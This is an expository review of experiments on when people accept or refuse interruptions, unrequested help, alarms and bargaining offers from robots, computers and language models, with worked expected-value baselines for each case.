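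Participants nevertheless rated the robot less helpful when it asked a question, in every condition. They rated it significantly more distracting only when it asked from 5 metres away or asked the open question about which station they were going to. The effects were often smaller than one point on a five-point scale. Mannem and colleagues conclude that how disruptive an interruption feels differs from how much it objectively disrupts people, and that researchers should measure both.

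The experiment made it difficult for an objective loss from questions to appear. A metronome set the walking pace, with five seconds between steps, so participants had time to stop and answer. In the interruption game, the principal loses a whole round by accepting a request, but here participants lost no walking time by answering a question. A question could only disturb their memory for about five seconds.

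The lower helpfulness ratings may also have been reasonable. A hidden operator controlled the robot, which always fetched the correct pen even if the participant answered wrongly. The questions contributed nothing to the task, and participants may have noticed this over 15 trials. The control trial always came first, so boredom or fatigue could also have lowered the later ratings.

Participants could not refuse the robot's questions, and no payoff weighed the words they remembered against the robot's success. The experiment therefore gives neither an acceptance rate nor a rational choice to compare it with. It does suggest how people could refuse too often, if they decide by how disruptive a question feels and questions feel more disruptive than they are. To test that, researchers would have to let people refuse and tell them what each answer was worth.

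### When the person and the robot can both be wrong

A robot may also ask a person to accept its judgement, and then the right answer depends on which of them knows better. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, using a game called Frozen Lake. The player steers a robot across an eight-by-eight grid to a goal, avoiding holes and slippery squares that lead to a fall. Fog covers part of the lake. The player identifies slippery squares with 90% accuracy in clear areas and 40% in fog, while the robot's accuracy is 75% everywhere. The robot can block a move or replace it with its own, and the player can accept this or resist. The player also has a sensor that is always right.

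The team's score for a round is

80 − steps − 10 × falls − 2 × sensor uses + 30 if the team reaches the goal.

The other experiments lack a joint payoff like this one, which makes it possible in principle to calculate when the player should accept. Suppose a square is equally likely to be slippery or safe, both types of error are equally common, and the player sees the square as safe but the robot sees it as slippery and blocks the move. In fog, the odds that the robot is right are (0.75 / 0.25) × (0.60 / 0.40) = 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 82%, so the player should usually accept. In a clear area, the odds are (0.75 / 0.25) × (0.10 / 0.90) = 1 to 3, or 25%. The robot is probably wrong, but a fall loses the player 10 points and sends them back to the start. Checking with the sensor loses 2 points, so it is usually better than ignoring the robot.

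Natarajan and colleagues measured the team's score and what players thought of the robot, but did not compare individual answers with such a baseline. In the first experiment, with data from 29 people, the robot followed a fixed rule about when to step in but varied how it did so. Teams scored higher with every kind of intervention than with none, and highest when the robot took control. Most players liked that robot least. They preferred one that blocked the move and explained why, although the explanations did not significantly improve the score.

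The researchers then built a robot that estimates each player's willingness to comply. The estimate starts with all probabilities of compliance equally likely and changes with each response. In the simplest version of this method, after n interventions of which the player has accepted k, the expected probability is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

A player who has accepted three out of four interventions therefore has an expected compliance probability of 4/6, or 67%. The robot uses its belief about compliance to simulate how the player might respond to different interventions, and chooses the action with the highest expected team score.

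This method counts checking with the sensor as opposing the robot, although checking is often sensible in a clear area. It also estimates a general tendency to comply, without separating foggy areas from clear ones. A player who accepts in fog and resists in clear areas may therefore appear inconsistent in the robot's estimate, even though both responses are sensible. Nanavati and colleagues avoided a similar confusion by separating a person's helpfulness from how busy they were.

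The adaptive robot still did better than the fixed rule. In an experiment with data from 25 new players, teams scored highest with it, and 17 players preferred it. Another version, designed to minimise the score, drove the average below zero, and all 22 players who ranked the robots put it last. The low scores do not show that players accepted bad advice, because the robot could override their moves.

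The researchers limited the sensor to five uses in this experiment so that players would have to rely on the robot, which may have increased the benefit of having a good robot. The original statistical tests also treated repeated rounds by the same player as independent. A revised version of *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* accounted for the repetition, and the adaptive robot's advantage remained significant.

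### Help that nobody asked for

AI assistants increasingly offer help instead of asking for it. People seem to have more to gain from accepting help than from giving it, but they may feel that the offer implies they are incompetent. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested this in two experiments with written scenarios. Participants imagined preparing a presentation for a client. In some scenarios they asked for help (*reactive* help), and in others the help came without a request (*anticipatory* help). They then rated how much the situation threatened their view of themselves as competent and independent (*self-threat*) and how willing they would be to accept the help.

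In the first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States read about help from either a colleague or ChatGPT. The average levels of self-threat were:

| Source of help | Reactive | Anticipatory |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

Participants found unrequested help more threatening than help they had asked for, whether it came from ChatGPT or a colleague. The small difference between the two sources was not significant for unrequested help, but participants who had asked for help found it more threatening from ChatGPT than from a colleague. Harari and Amir suggest that people are used to exchanging favours with colleagues, which makes requested help easier to accept, but that this norm doesn't extend to AI.

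People's preference in the interruption game for a partner they thought was a person is hard to compare with this result, because that partner was asking for help rather than offering it. A worker who feels inadequate when ChatGPT offers to help with a presentation has no obvious reason to feel that way when a program asks where its goal is.

The second experiment, with 571 participants, compared an AI assistant that offered unrequested help and waited for an answer with one that provided it automatically. Average self-threat was 2.93 for offers and 2.84 for automatic help, compared with 2.47 for help that participants had requested. The difference between offers and automatic help was not significant. If the groups were of equal size, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from offers being about 0.2 points less threatening to about 0.4 points more threatening. Asking first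 is therefore unlikely to reduce self-threat much, at least in a short written scenario.

Participants who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help. In the second experiment, willingness was 0.47 points lower for each additional point of self-threat. Offers raised self-threat by 0.46 points compared with requested help, which implies that they reduced willingness by 0.46 × 0.47 ≈ 0.22 points through self-threat. This is small compared with the variation between people, as willingness to accept an offer had a standard deviation of 1.51. The researchers did not vary self-threat independently of the type of help, so the link between threat and willingness may not be causal. For example, people who dislike AI might report both more threat and less willingness.

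These experiments had no payoff that could define a rational answer, because participants received no actual help, the scenarios did not specify how useful the help would be, and participants reported only what they intended to do. If self-threat is unpleasant, turning down mildly useful help to avoid it could be the better choice. The results are evidence of what makes people less willing to accept help, but not of how often they turn down help they should take.

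*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a field study by JetBrains Research, followed 15 professional programmers at work as they used an assistant that suggested improvements to their code without being asked. It intervened 229 times over five days. The programmers accepted suggestions more readily just after a commit, when they had saved a finished set of changes, than in the middle of a task. They probably lost less by stopping at that point, as players did late in the interruption game. But they may also have been more willing to think about quality once the code worked. Without a value for each suggestion, the higher acceptance rate does not show that their answers were better.

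## Alarms and alerts that people may answer, postpone or ignore

An alarm is a request for attention. In an experiment its value is easier to calculate than that of an unrequested suggestion about code, because researchers can set how often the alarm is true and how much a true one is worth. Let p be the probability that the alarm is true, L the loss that a person avoids by answering a true one, and c the cost of leaving the task at hand. The person should answer when

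pL > c,

which means whenever p is above c/L.

Suppose that half of the alarms are true, that answering a true one saves 4 points, and that answering any alarm, true or false, loses 1 point. Answering raises the expected score when the chance that an alarm is true is above 1/4, so the person should answer every alarm. Doing so earns an average of 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 point per alarm, while answering half of them at random earns 0.5.

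Someone who answers a random share r of the alarms scores an average of r(pL − c) per alarm. If pL is greater than c, raising r always raises the score, and if pL is less than c, raising r always lowers it. A person who cannot tell true alarms from false ones should therefore answer all of them or none. Higher stakes reduce how likely an alarm must be to be true for answering to be worthwhile, but answering only some alarms at random is still never the best policy.

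Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose it goes off in 99% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones, and one case in a thousand is dangerous. In 100,000 cases, it will catch 99 of the 100 dangers and raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are true. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, designers do not always realise that many false alarms can lead people to ignore the system altogether, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*.

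Ignoring a detector whose alarms are usually false may be the right choice. If answering an alarm loses 1 point and 2% of alarms are true, people should ignore them when answering a true alarm saves 4 points, but answer them when it saves 100. Disaster warnings are closer to the 100-point case, but Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who worked on a study of the cry-wolf effect at Osnabrück University, says in Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that a lot of research hints that false alarms make people more reluctant to respond.

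### Matching the alarm's reliability

*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss's 1993 dissertation at the University of Central Florida, reports the best-known experiment on this question. Alarms interrupted 138 students while they worked on one of two computer tasks. The share of true alarms was 25%, 50% or 75%, and the alarms' urgency was low, medium or high. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, report that about 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, which is called *probability matching*. About 10% answered all the alarms or none.

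With the payoffs from the example, matching loses no points when 25% of the alarms are true, because answering and ignoring have the same expected value at that threshold. When 50% are true, matching earns an average of 0.5 points per alarm, compared with 1 for answering every alarm. When 75% are true, it earns 1.5 instead of 2.

The alarms differed in urgency, which complicates this reading. A student who thought only urgent alarms were worth answering would have a good reason to ignore the rest, and could end up with a response rate that looks like matching. But Bliss found that urgency and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly, so few students can have followed such a strict rule.

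Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used a wider range of reliabilities and explicit payoffs. Their participants ran a simulated chemical plant. They did subtraction problems to order supplies, at 1.5 points per correct order, while containers of the finished product passed a quality check. A red light meant that a container was probably faulty, and the participant could send it back for rework or let it pass. A right decision earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2. Reworking a container after a true alarm was therefore 4 points better than letting it pass, and after a false alarm it was 4 points worse, which gives an average benefit of

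4p − 4(1 − p) = 8p − 4

and a threshold of one half.

In the first of four experiments, 56 students worked in five groups, whose alarms were true 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. They practised on 100 containers with a buzzer that sounded after every mistake, and then the experimenters told them how often their alarms were true. In the main part, which had no buzzer, average response rates rose with the alarms' reliability and appeared to match it almost perfectly up to 50%.

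The average was misleading because most people answered either nearly all of their alarms or almost none. Among the 35 people whose alarms were true at most half of the time, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, three answered nearly all of them, and 16 mixed answering and ignoring. Among the 21 people with more reliable alarms, 16 answered nearly all and five mixed. If half of a group always answers and half never does, the group's response rate is 50% although nobody in it is matching.

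The people who mixed did not match very closely either:

| Alarms that were true | Better answer | Average response rate of those who mixed | Their average loss per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ignore | 20% | 0.64 points |
| 30% | ignore | 47% | 0.75 points |
| 50% | either | 66% | 0 |
| 70% | rework | 84% | 0.26 points |

At every level, participants answered more often than matching would require. Manzey and colleagues describe the 30% group as matching because its response rate did not differ significantly from 30%. But the rate was 17 percentage points above 30%, a gap as large as the one in the 50% group, and the test included only five people, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

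Mixing was also most common in the 50% group, where it did no harm because the two answers had equal payoffs, apart from the moment it took to click. Seven of the 21 people who mixed were in this group. The other 14, a quarter of all participants, lost points by mixing. That is a much smaller share than the 90% in the earlier experiment. Practice with feedback and exact figures may have helped, although the studies also differed in their tasks.

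### Why people answer only some alarms

Psychologists have mostly studied matching in a simpler game, in which people repeatedly guess whether a ball will appear on the left or the right of a screen. If it appears on the left 70% of the time, always guessing left is correct 70% of the time, while matching, or guessing left 70% of the time, is correct only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. In a related task in *Does Explicit Expectation Really Affect Preparation?*, people predicted 42% of stimuli correctly, although they would have got 60% correct by always naming the most frequent one.

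One explanation is that people are looking for a pattern. Random sequences are rare in everyday life, and someone who believes that the ball follows a rule sometimes has to guess the less likely outcome to test it. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* cites evidence that people who match when there is no pattern do better than others when there is one, which would be hard to explain if matchers were simply careless. *Learning predictive statistics from temporal sequences* found that people were closer to matching when they could learn only how often each symbol occurred, and moved towards always choosing the most likely symbol when the sequence had more structure. This also fits the explanation, since people who have found a pattern can stop searching for one.

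Incomplete learning is a competing explanation for probability matching. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* attributes it to people continuing to try the less rewarding option and giving too much weight to the latest outcomes. Someone who has just answered two false alarms may ignore the next one, then start answering again after hearing of a real fault.

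The chemical plant experiment is a useful test of both accounts because participants received no feedback in the main part, so they had no recent outcomes to react to and could not learn by experimenting or check whether a suspected pattern was real. Some still mixed, perhaps from habits formed during practice. Neither account explains why they answered more alarms than matching requires. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these people were reluctant to ignore an alarm and mixed as a compromise between safety and their other work.

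Participants also probably knew roughly how reliable the alarm was, since their estimates after practice were mostly close to the truth, even before they saw the exact figures. But people don't always choose in line with their estimates, even when those are correct. In *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, Barron and Yechiam (2009) used three laboratory experiments and a field study to investigate how people can overestimate the chance of a rare event and yet give it too little weight when they choose. An operator could therefore overestimate how often a rarely true alarm is right and still ignore it too often.

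Alternatively, a feature of each alarm, such as its loudness, may indicate whether it is true. Suppose half of all alarms are loud, and 80% of the loud ones and 20% of the quiet ones are true, so that half of all alarms are true. If answering a true alarm saves 4 points and answering any alarm loses 1 point, answering a loud alarm gains 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 2.2 points on average, and answering a quiet one gains −0.2. A person who answers only the loud alarms earns an average of 1.1 points per alarm, compared with 1 point for answering them all. This person's response rate is 50%, the same as under matching, but they are following the expected-value baseline exactly.

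Separate response rates for true and false alarms distinguish selection from matching, as with beneficial and harmful requests. The selective person answers 80% of the true alarms and 20% of the false ones, whereas a matcher with no information about which alarms are true answers 50% of each. People at the plant could not tell whether a particular alarm was true, so this kind of selection cannot explain why they answered some alarms and not others.

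Cues can also mislead. In *Spatial Proximity Of Multiple Alarms And The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the number of other alarms and their distance changed how confident 30 students were in an alarm whose reliability they knew. In a real plant, several alarms close together may well point to a real fault, but if the stated reliability already allows for that, a student who adjusts for the other alarms is counting the same evidence twice. Tone can be a more helpful cue. Fallon (2004), in *Combating Cry Wolf*, found that people reacted more appropriately to spoken alarms that sounded urgent, and that urgency reduced the harm from the cry-wolf effect.

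### When people can check an alarm first

Operators can often check other instruments before they act. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 new participants inspect the heat distribution in a container, and this inspection always showed whether the alarm was true. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the participant could not do arithmetic.

Without a check, the better of the two answers is wrong 10% of the time whether 10% or 90% of the alarms are true. A check saves 4 points whenever it prevents a mistake, so it is worth 0.4 points in both groups, compared with 2 points when 50% of the alarms are true. The researchers therefore expected people to check most at 50% and least at 10% and 90%.

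Participants in the 10% group instead checked nearly all alarms, and none ignored as many as nine in ten. Those in the 90% group mostly sent the container for rework without checking it. Participants accepted a small risk of reworking a good container but not an equal risk of passing a faulty one, although the two mistakes had the same payoff. They may have applied the usual assumption that missing a fault is worse than a false alarm.

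Manzey and colleagues call the behaviour in the 10% group "over-checking", but under their own payoffs it probably lost participants few points. By the detector's published error rates, a block of 100 containers produced about 42 alarms in this group, 4.2 of them true. Checking every alarm instead of ignoring them all gained 4 points per true alarm, or about 17 points. But people in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed about 14 fewer orders per block than the corresponding groups in the first experiment, a loss of 21 points. On these figures, checking every alarm was about 4 points worse than ignoring them all. In the 30% group, with about 14 true alarms per block, checking gained 56 points and was clearly worth the time. These estimates are rough because they compare different people and assume that all three groups lost the same number of orders.

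Participants for whom 90% of alarms were true did surprisingly badly, making the right decision on 87% of alarms when reworking a container after every alarm would have been right 90% of the time. Checking always led to the right answer, and reworking without checking could be wrong only for the 10% of alarms that were false, so these participants must have ignored some true alarms.

In a third experiment, with 60 people, a check took about 14 seconds, and people checked only slightly less. They had little reason to cut back further, since they completed 59.0 orders, almost the same as the 58.8 completed by people with the quicker check in their first block.

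Adding a third task had a larger effect. Another 60 people also had to exchange coolant, for 7.5 points per completed exchange. Those in the 10% group ignored most alarms, while those in the 70% group answered most of them directly. This is broadly what the baseline recommends when time becomes more valuable. But people still checked alarms that were 30% true more often than those that were 70% true, so the extra work did not remove their greater fear of missing a fault.

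### Alerts with advice from an AI system

An AI system can provide a partial check by advising whether an alert is worth attention. Suppose that 10% of a company's security alerts are real, and that the system is four times as likely to mark an alert as real when it is real as when it is false. That mark raises the probability that an alert is real from 10% to 31% (from odds of 1:9 to 4:9). If the threshold for investigating is 25%, an analyst should ignore an alert without advice but investigate one that the system has marked as real.

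Two recent projects apply this idea to security analysts, who decide which alerts to investigate and which to dismiss. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) had participants judge real and false alerts with AI recommendations and four styles of explanation, and recorded how often they changed their first judgement after reading the explanation. This measure also counts analysts who drop a correct suspicion because the explanation sounds convincing, but a change is an improvement only if it moves the answer to the right side of the threshold.

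*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) addresses the threshold more directly, by adjusting the trust signals an analyst sees to suit the decision at hand. It tests the idea in simulation. A matching study with 25 cybersecurity students and 15 practitioners is still only planned, so it is not yet known whether analysts would follow such signals.

In one experiment from *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), 33 people judged a system that detected people perfectly, missed some, or missed some and also raised false alarms. These judgements may influence whether people later answer the system's alerts, but they are not answers to alerts. An operator who thinks poorly of a detector may still be right to stop the train when it raises an alert.

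### Choosing the moment

Many alerts can wait, and postponing one is worthwhile if it reduces what the person loses by leaving their task by more than it reduces the alert's value. For example, if leaving the task loses 3 points now but only 1 point in ten seconds, and the delay makes the alert worth half a point less, waiting saves 1.5 points.

Leaving a task can lead to mistakes after the person returns to it. *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design* (McFarlane and Latorella, 2002) describes a flight simulation in which airline pilots' procedures were about 53% more likely to contain errors when an instruction from air traffic control interrupted them. The paper distinguishes interruptions that come at once (*immediate*), when the person chooses (*negotiated*), when a program rates the moment as suitable (*mediated*), and at fixed times (*scheduled*).

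*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) tested all four methods on 36 people playing a video game. Diplomats jumped from an embassy, and the player moved stretcher-bearers to bounce each one three times towards a truck. During each trial of four and a half minutes, 80 small puzzles also arrived, in which the player had to match shapes or colours. A puzzle hid the game, which kept running. In the negotiated version, a puzzle only flashed on the screen for 0.15 seconds, and the player could then open it, postpone it or ignore it.

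When puzzles interrupted them, people saved the most diplomats if they could choose when to do the puzzles, and the fewest if the puzzles came on a schedule, every 25 seconds. One participant saved 80 of 118 diplomats without interruptions, 65 when choosing the moment, 46 with immediate or mediated puzzles and 39 with scheduled ones. But people finished puzzles later and left more of them undone when they could choose than when they were interrupted immediately. They also got fewer puzzles wrong, though this may be mainly because they attempted fewer, since the share of attempted puzzles they got wrong was not significantly lower.

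McFarlane's impression, which he did not test statistically, was that people used this freedom in different ways. Some seemed to keep track of the falling diplomats. They put the stretcher-bearers where the next diplomat would land, solved one puzzle and returned to the game in time. Others let puzzles pile up while the game was busy and then solved them all in a row, apparently unaware of how many diplomats had jumped in the meantime. They could have returned to the game after any puzzle, but finishing one brought up the next, and they seemed to feel obliged to solve it.

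Whether people postponed too much depends on how many puzzles a diplomat is worth, which McFarlane did not specify. He told participants only that the two tasks were equally important, and nearly everyone received $20 regardless of performance. He recommends negotiated interruption unless small delays matter, in which case he recommends immediate interruption. That advice follows from the trade-off he measured, but it does not show that individual players chose good times to answer interruptions.

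Not everyone wanted the choice, either. Seventeen participants liked the negotiated version best, but nine ranked it third or last. Choosing also takes attention, and a program that picked good moments could spare people that effort. McFarlane's mediator estimated how busy a player was from the number of diplomats in the air, and held puzzles back when there were many. But diplomats fell unseen while the player solved a puzzle. When the player returned, the screen was empty, so the program treated this as a quiet moment and sent more puzzles. McFarlane suggests measuring how fast diplomats jump instead of how many are still in the air. Three participants proposed that the program choose the moment by default and let the player overrule it at any time.

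## Bargaining offers from computers and from people

Unlike ignoring an alarm, refusing an offer in bargaining takes money away from whoever made it, and some people refuse for that reason.

In the *ultimatum game*, two players divide a sum of money, such as $10. The *proposer* suggests a split, and the *responder* accepts or refuses it. If the responder accepts, each player receives the suggested amount. If the responder refuses, neither receives anything, and the game ends.

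A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, since refusing always pays zero. Accepting also maximizes the joint payoff, because the pair receives $10 if the responder accepts and nothing otherwise. Unlike in the interruption game, the responder doesn't have to guess what the partner knows or will do next, so mistaken beliefs about the partner cannot make refusing look profitable.

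A proposer who expects the responder to accept any amount above zero should offer the smallest possible amount. In practice, proposers most often offer about half of the total, and responders refuse about half of the offers near 20%, according to earlier research reviewed in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues, 2003).

### The same offer from a person and from a computer

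Sanfey and colleagues had 19 people play the responder in a brain scanner. Before the scan, each participant met ten people who would supposedly make the offers. The participant then answered one offer from each of them and ten from a computer, in random order. Both sets contained five offers of $5, one of $3, two of $2 and two of $1, always out of $10. The experimenters had fixed the "human" offers beforehand, but no participant voiced any suspicion afterwards.

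Participants accepted every offer of $5 and most offers of $3. They accepted the smaller offers much less often when a person seemed to have made them:

| Offer | Accepted from a "person" | Accepted from a computer | Average loss, "person" | Average loss, computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 53% | 84% | $0.95 | $0.32 |
| $1 | 39% | 66% | $0.61 | $0.34 |

The rates for the computer are reconstructed from the published test statistics, which fit 6 refusals in 38 offers of $2 and 13 refusals in 38 offers of $1. Both differences between the partners were significant, but the tests apparently treated all the answers as independent even though each participant gave several.

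The ten offers in a set totaled $34. By refusing offers of $1 and $2, the average participant gave up $3.11 of this when the offers seemed to come from people and $1.32 when they came from a computer.

Some participants might have refused in order to look tough, because they later played one round of another game with each of the same people. But Sanfey and colleagues found nearly the same refusal rates in an unpublished experiment without the later game.

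In the scans, unfair offers from people raised activity in the anterior insula more than the same offers from a computer did. Other studies link this brain region to anger and disgust, and participants with more activity there also refused more unfair offers. These results fit the idea that people refuse because they are angry, but the region also responds to pain, hunger and thirst, so its activity alone does not show that participants were angry. An angry refusal is also not necessarily a mistake, and the researchers acknowledge that an emotional response may have a rational basis, such as punishing an unfair offer.

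### Disliking an unequal split

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt gave the standard account of such refusals in 1999. In their model of *inequity aversion*, people dislike having less than others and, usually to a lesser degree, having more. If x is a person's own money and y is the partner's, the person's satisfaction is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

The weight α measures how much the person minds being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead. Refusing leaves both players with zero, so U = 0. An offer of s out of $10, where s is less than 5, leaves the responder behind by 10 − 2s, and accepting it gives

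U = s − α(10 − 2s).

A responder offered $2 ends up $6 behind, so U = 2 − 6α, and accepts only if α is below one third. For an offer of $1, which leaves a gap of $8, α must be below one eighth, and for an offer of $3 it must be below three quarters.

If people chose exactly as the formula recommends, the acceptance rates would show how these weights vary. About half of the participants would have an α below one third towards human partners, and about four in ten would have one below one eighth. Few would have an α above three quarters, since most people accepted $3.

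A computer has no use for the money it wins, so people may not mind ending up with less than it does. Someone who doesn't mind has an α of zero towards the computer and should accept every positive offer. Participants still refused 16% of the computer's $2 offers and 34% of its $1 offers, but noise could account for this. Logit choice with λ = 0.75 per dollar and no concern for fairness predicts similar refusal rates of 18% and 32%.

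Noise cannot explain how people answered human partners. If λ were low enough to produce a 53% acceptance rate at $2, people would also refuse about 43% of even splits, but nobody refused one.

The formula does not explain why people might set α to zero for a machine. They may feel that nobody has come out ahead of them, because a computer cannot spend $8, or that nobody is to blame, because a computer did not mean to treat them badly. An experiment could distinguish these reasons by having a machine make the offer and a person receive the machine's share. If people refuse because another person ends up with more, they should go back to refusing. If they refuse in order to punish whoever made the offer, they should accept, because refusing would hurt someone who had no part in it.

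### Bargaining with a language model

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) used a longer game that comes close to this test. At the University of Osaka, 78 students bargained over 100 points for ten rounds. One group of 26 played against each other, and two groups of 26 played against GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. Each round, students in the first group got a new partner and the others started a new game against the AI. A round had up to three stages. Player 1 made the opening offer. If Player 2 refused it, Player 2 made a counteroffer, and if Player 1 refused that, Player 1 made a final offer. If Player 2 refused the final offer, both got nothing.

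Player 1's points kept only 60% of their value with each stage of delay, and Player 2's kept only 40%. The experimenters paid each student for one round picked at random, at 40 yen per point.

Working backwards gives the baseline for players who care only about money. In the final stage, Player 2 gets nothing by refusing, so Player 1 can keep practically all 100 points. After two delays, these are worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 points to Player 1. To match that, Player 2's counteroffer must give Player 1 60 points, which are worth 60 × 0.6 = 36 after one delay. Player 2 keeps the other 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16. Player 1 therefore needs to offer only 16 points at the start, and Player 2 should accept anything above that.

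This argument assumes that each player expects the other to reason in the same way, but that assumption isn't needed to assess GPT-5.4's offers to the students. The model offered 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers. A student who refused 40 points could at best get all 100 points in the next stage, when they would be worth only 40. Refusing could therefore never earn more than accepting, whatever the student believed about the model.

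Fu and colleagues call an offer unfair if it gives the responder fewer than 50 points. The acceptance rates below are for these offers, while the average points cover all offers:

| Who made the offer | Unfair offers accepted | Responder's average points | Points from accepting every opening offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 85.3% | 38.0 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.4, with a possible human beneficiary | 97.6% | 40.2 | 40.7 |

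In the ordinary AI group, students lost an average of 3.3 points per round by refusing offers, or 24 points for each refusal. Students who refused the AI's offer asked for an average of about 81 points in their counteroffer, which would have been worth only about 32 even if the AI had agreed. Misunderstanding the rules is unlikely to explain the refusals, because everyone had to pass a quiz that included this kind of calculation.

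In this game, people accepted unfair offers from a machine no more often than unfair offers from a person, unlike in the scanner experiment. But the unfair offers here were much less unfair. Those from students averaged about 39 points, close to the model's 40, whereas acceptance rates in the scanner experiment differed for offers of 10% and 20% of the total. Refusing also did not end the game, so some students may have refused in order to haggle. For both reasons, refusals in this game are weaker evidence of a wish to punish than refusals in the ultimatum game.

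With practice, students became more willing to accept the AI's offers, and in the second half of the experiment they accepted unfair offers from people significantly less often than those from the AI. One explanation is that some early refusals of the AI's offers were bargaining mistakes that became less common with practice, while refusals of people's offers reflected a lasting dislike of unfairness. Fu and colleagues instead suggest that with experience students came to see unfair offers from people as more deliberate. The evidence for either explanation is limited, because there were only 15 refusals of unfair offers from students in total, and the comparison uses only those from the later rounds.

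Compared with people who had played against the AI, people who had played against other students also reported more anger and disappointment, and more refusal of unfair offers or retaliation against them. These reports fit the idea that people take an unfair offer less personally when it comes from a machine, even though overall acceptance rates were almost the same.

### When a person receives the machine's money

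In the third group, each student had a 50% chance of being paid for their own points and a 50% chance of being paid for the points that an AI player had won against somebody else. Refusing the AI's offer could therefore reduce another student's payment. The experimenters told students only that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings. They did not explain the effect on other students because they wanted to avoid suggesting how people should behave.

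Refusals of unfair offers fell from 18 out of 129 to 3 out of 126. Halving the chance that a student's own points would count also halved what the student could expect to lose by refusing, which on its own should have led to more refusals. Concern for the other student is a likely reason for the fall, although many students said afterwards that the payment rule had not strongly affected their decisions.

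The statistical significance of this difference depends on the method. In a test that treats every answer as independent, the probability that a difference this large would arise by chance is below one in a thousand. But each student gave several answers, and in a regression that allows for this, the probability is about one in forty. The effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain because each group had only 26 students.

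The result is evidence against the idea that people refuse simply because another person would end up with more. If they did, linking the AI's 60 points to a person should have increased refusals. But the result does not completely rule the idea out, because the payment rule gave every student the same chance of receiving an AI's earnings. A student who judged fairness by those chances may have thought a split of 60 to 40 was fair.

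In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024) varied the type of algorithm and whether its earnings went to a person. One algorithm imitated human behaviour, another maximised its gains, and a third came without an explanation. People generally treated all three much like human opponents, but were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person.

A proposer gives up money by offering more, which helps the beneficiary, whereas a responder gives it up by refusing, which leaves the beneficiary with nothing. The students in Osaka gave up less money as responders when a person could benefit, but as proposers they did not offer the AI significantly more. Their offers to it averaged 38.3 points with a possible beneficiary and 38.2 without one. Both experiments suggest that it matters who receives a machine's money, but the effect on acceptance is clear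 only in Osaka.

Other work makes it hard to state a general rule about machines. According to Fu and colleagues, a 2025 study by Borthakur, Diep and Plaks found that people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from people, the opposite of the result in the scanner. In *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022), 480 people played an ultimatum game that let responders choose their partner, and many preferred a person to an autonomous AI even when it cost them money. They could have preferred people because they disliked machines, even if they would accept the same offers from both.

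### What people expect of a language model

In a multi-stage bargaining game, what people expect of a partner can affect how much they offer or hold out for. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) studied such expectations with a guessing game. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins £3.

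The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 67, and choosing a higher number makes little sense. If nobody chooses more than 67, the target cannot exceed about 44. If everyone keeps reasoning this way, the only choice left is zero, so a lower choice often means that a player expects the others to reason further.

The 72 students played first against one another and then against ChatGPT and Claude, and learned the results only at the end. Their average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the models. The number who chose zero rose from three (4.2%) to eleven (15.3%). Six of the eleven explained that the models could work out that zero was the answer. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize, although the three players would have shared it if they had all chosen any other number.

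Both models chose 50. (They were ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which later models have far surpassed.) The students who chose zero had therefore overestimated the models' reasoning, but they still won. With choices of 0, 50 and 50, the target is about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any number below 50 would have won.

Some of the drop from 29 to 23 may reflect practice, because the game against the models always came after the games against people. In one of the four sessions, the matching game against people was the first task. Without that session, the difference falls to about 4 and is no longer significant. The finding that the most able students drove the change is also uncertain, because the article gives their number as 12 in one place and 17 in another.

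In Osaka, GPT-5.4 refused 17% of the unfair offers that students made in the ordinary AI group, which might surprise someone who expects a language model to be rational and accept low offers. In all 20 cases, its counteroffer would have given it less, after the reduction for delay, than the offer it had just refused.

### Why a human partner can raise or lower acceptance

When people thought they were dealing with a person, they were more willing to accept small early gains in the interruption game, which moved them towards the baseline, but less willing to accept small offers in the scanner experiment, which moved them away from it.

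The effect of a refusal on the partner may explain the reversal. Refusing a request for information withholds help from someone who has done nothing wrong, whereas refusing $2 out of $10 takes $8 away from someone who tried to keep it. If people care more about how they treat other people than about how they treat machines, they may be both more helpful to a person who needs something and harsher towards one who has treated them unfairly.

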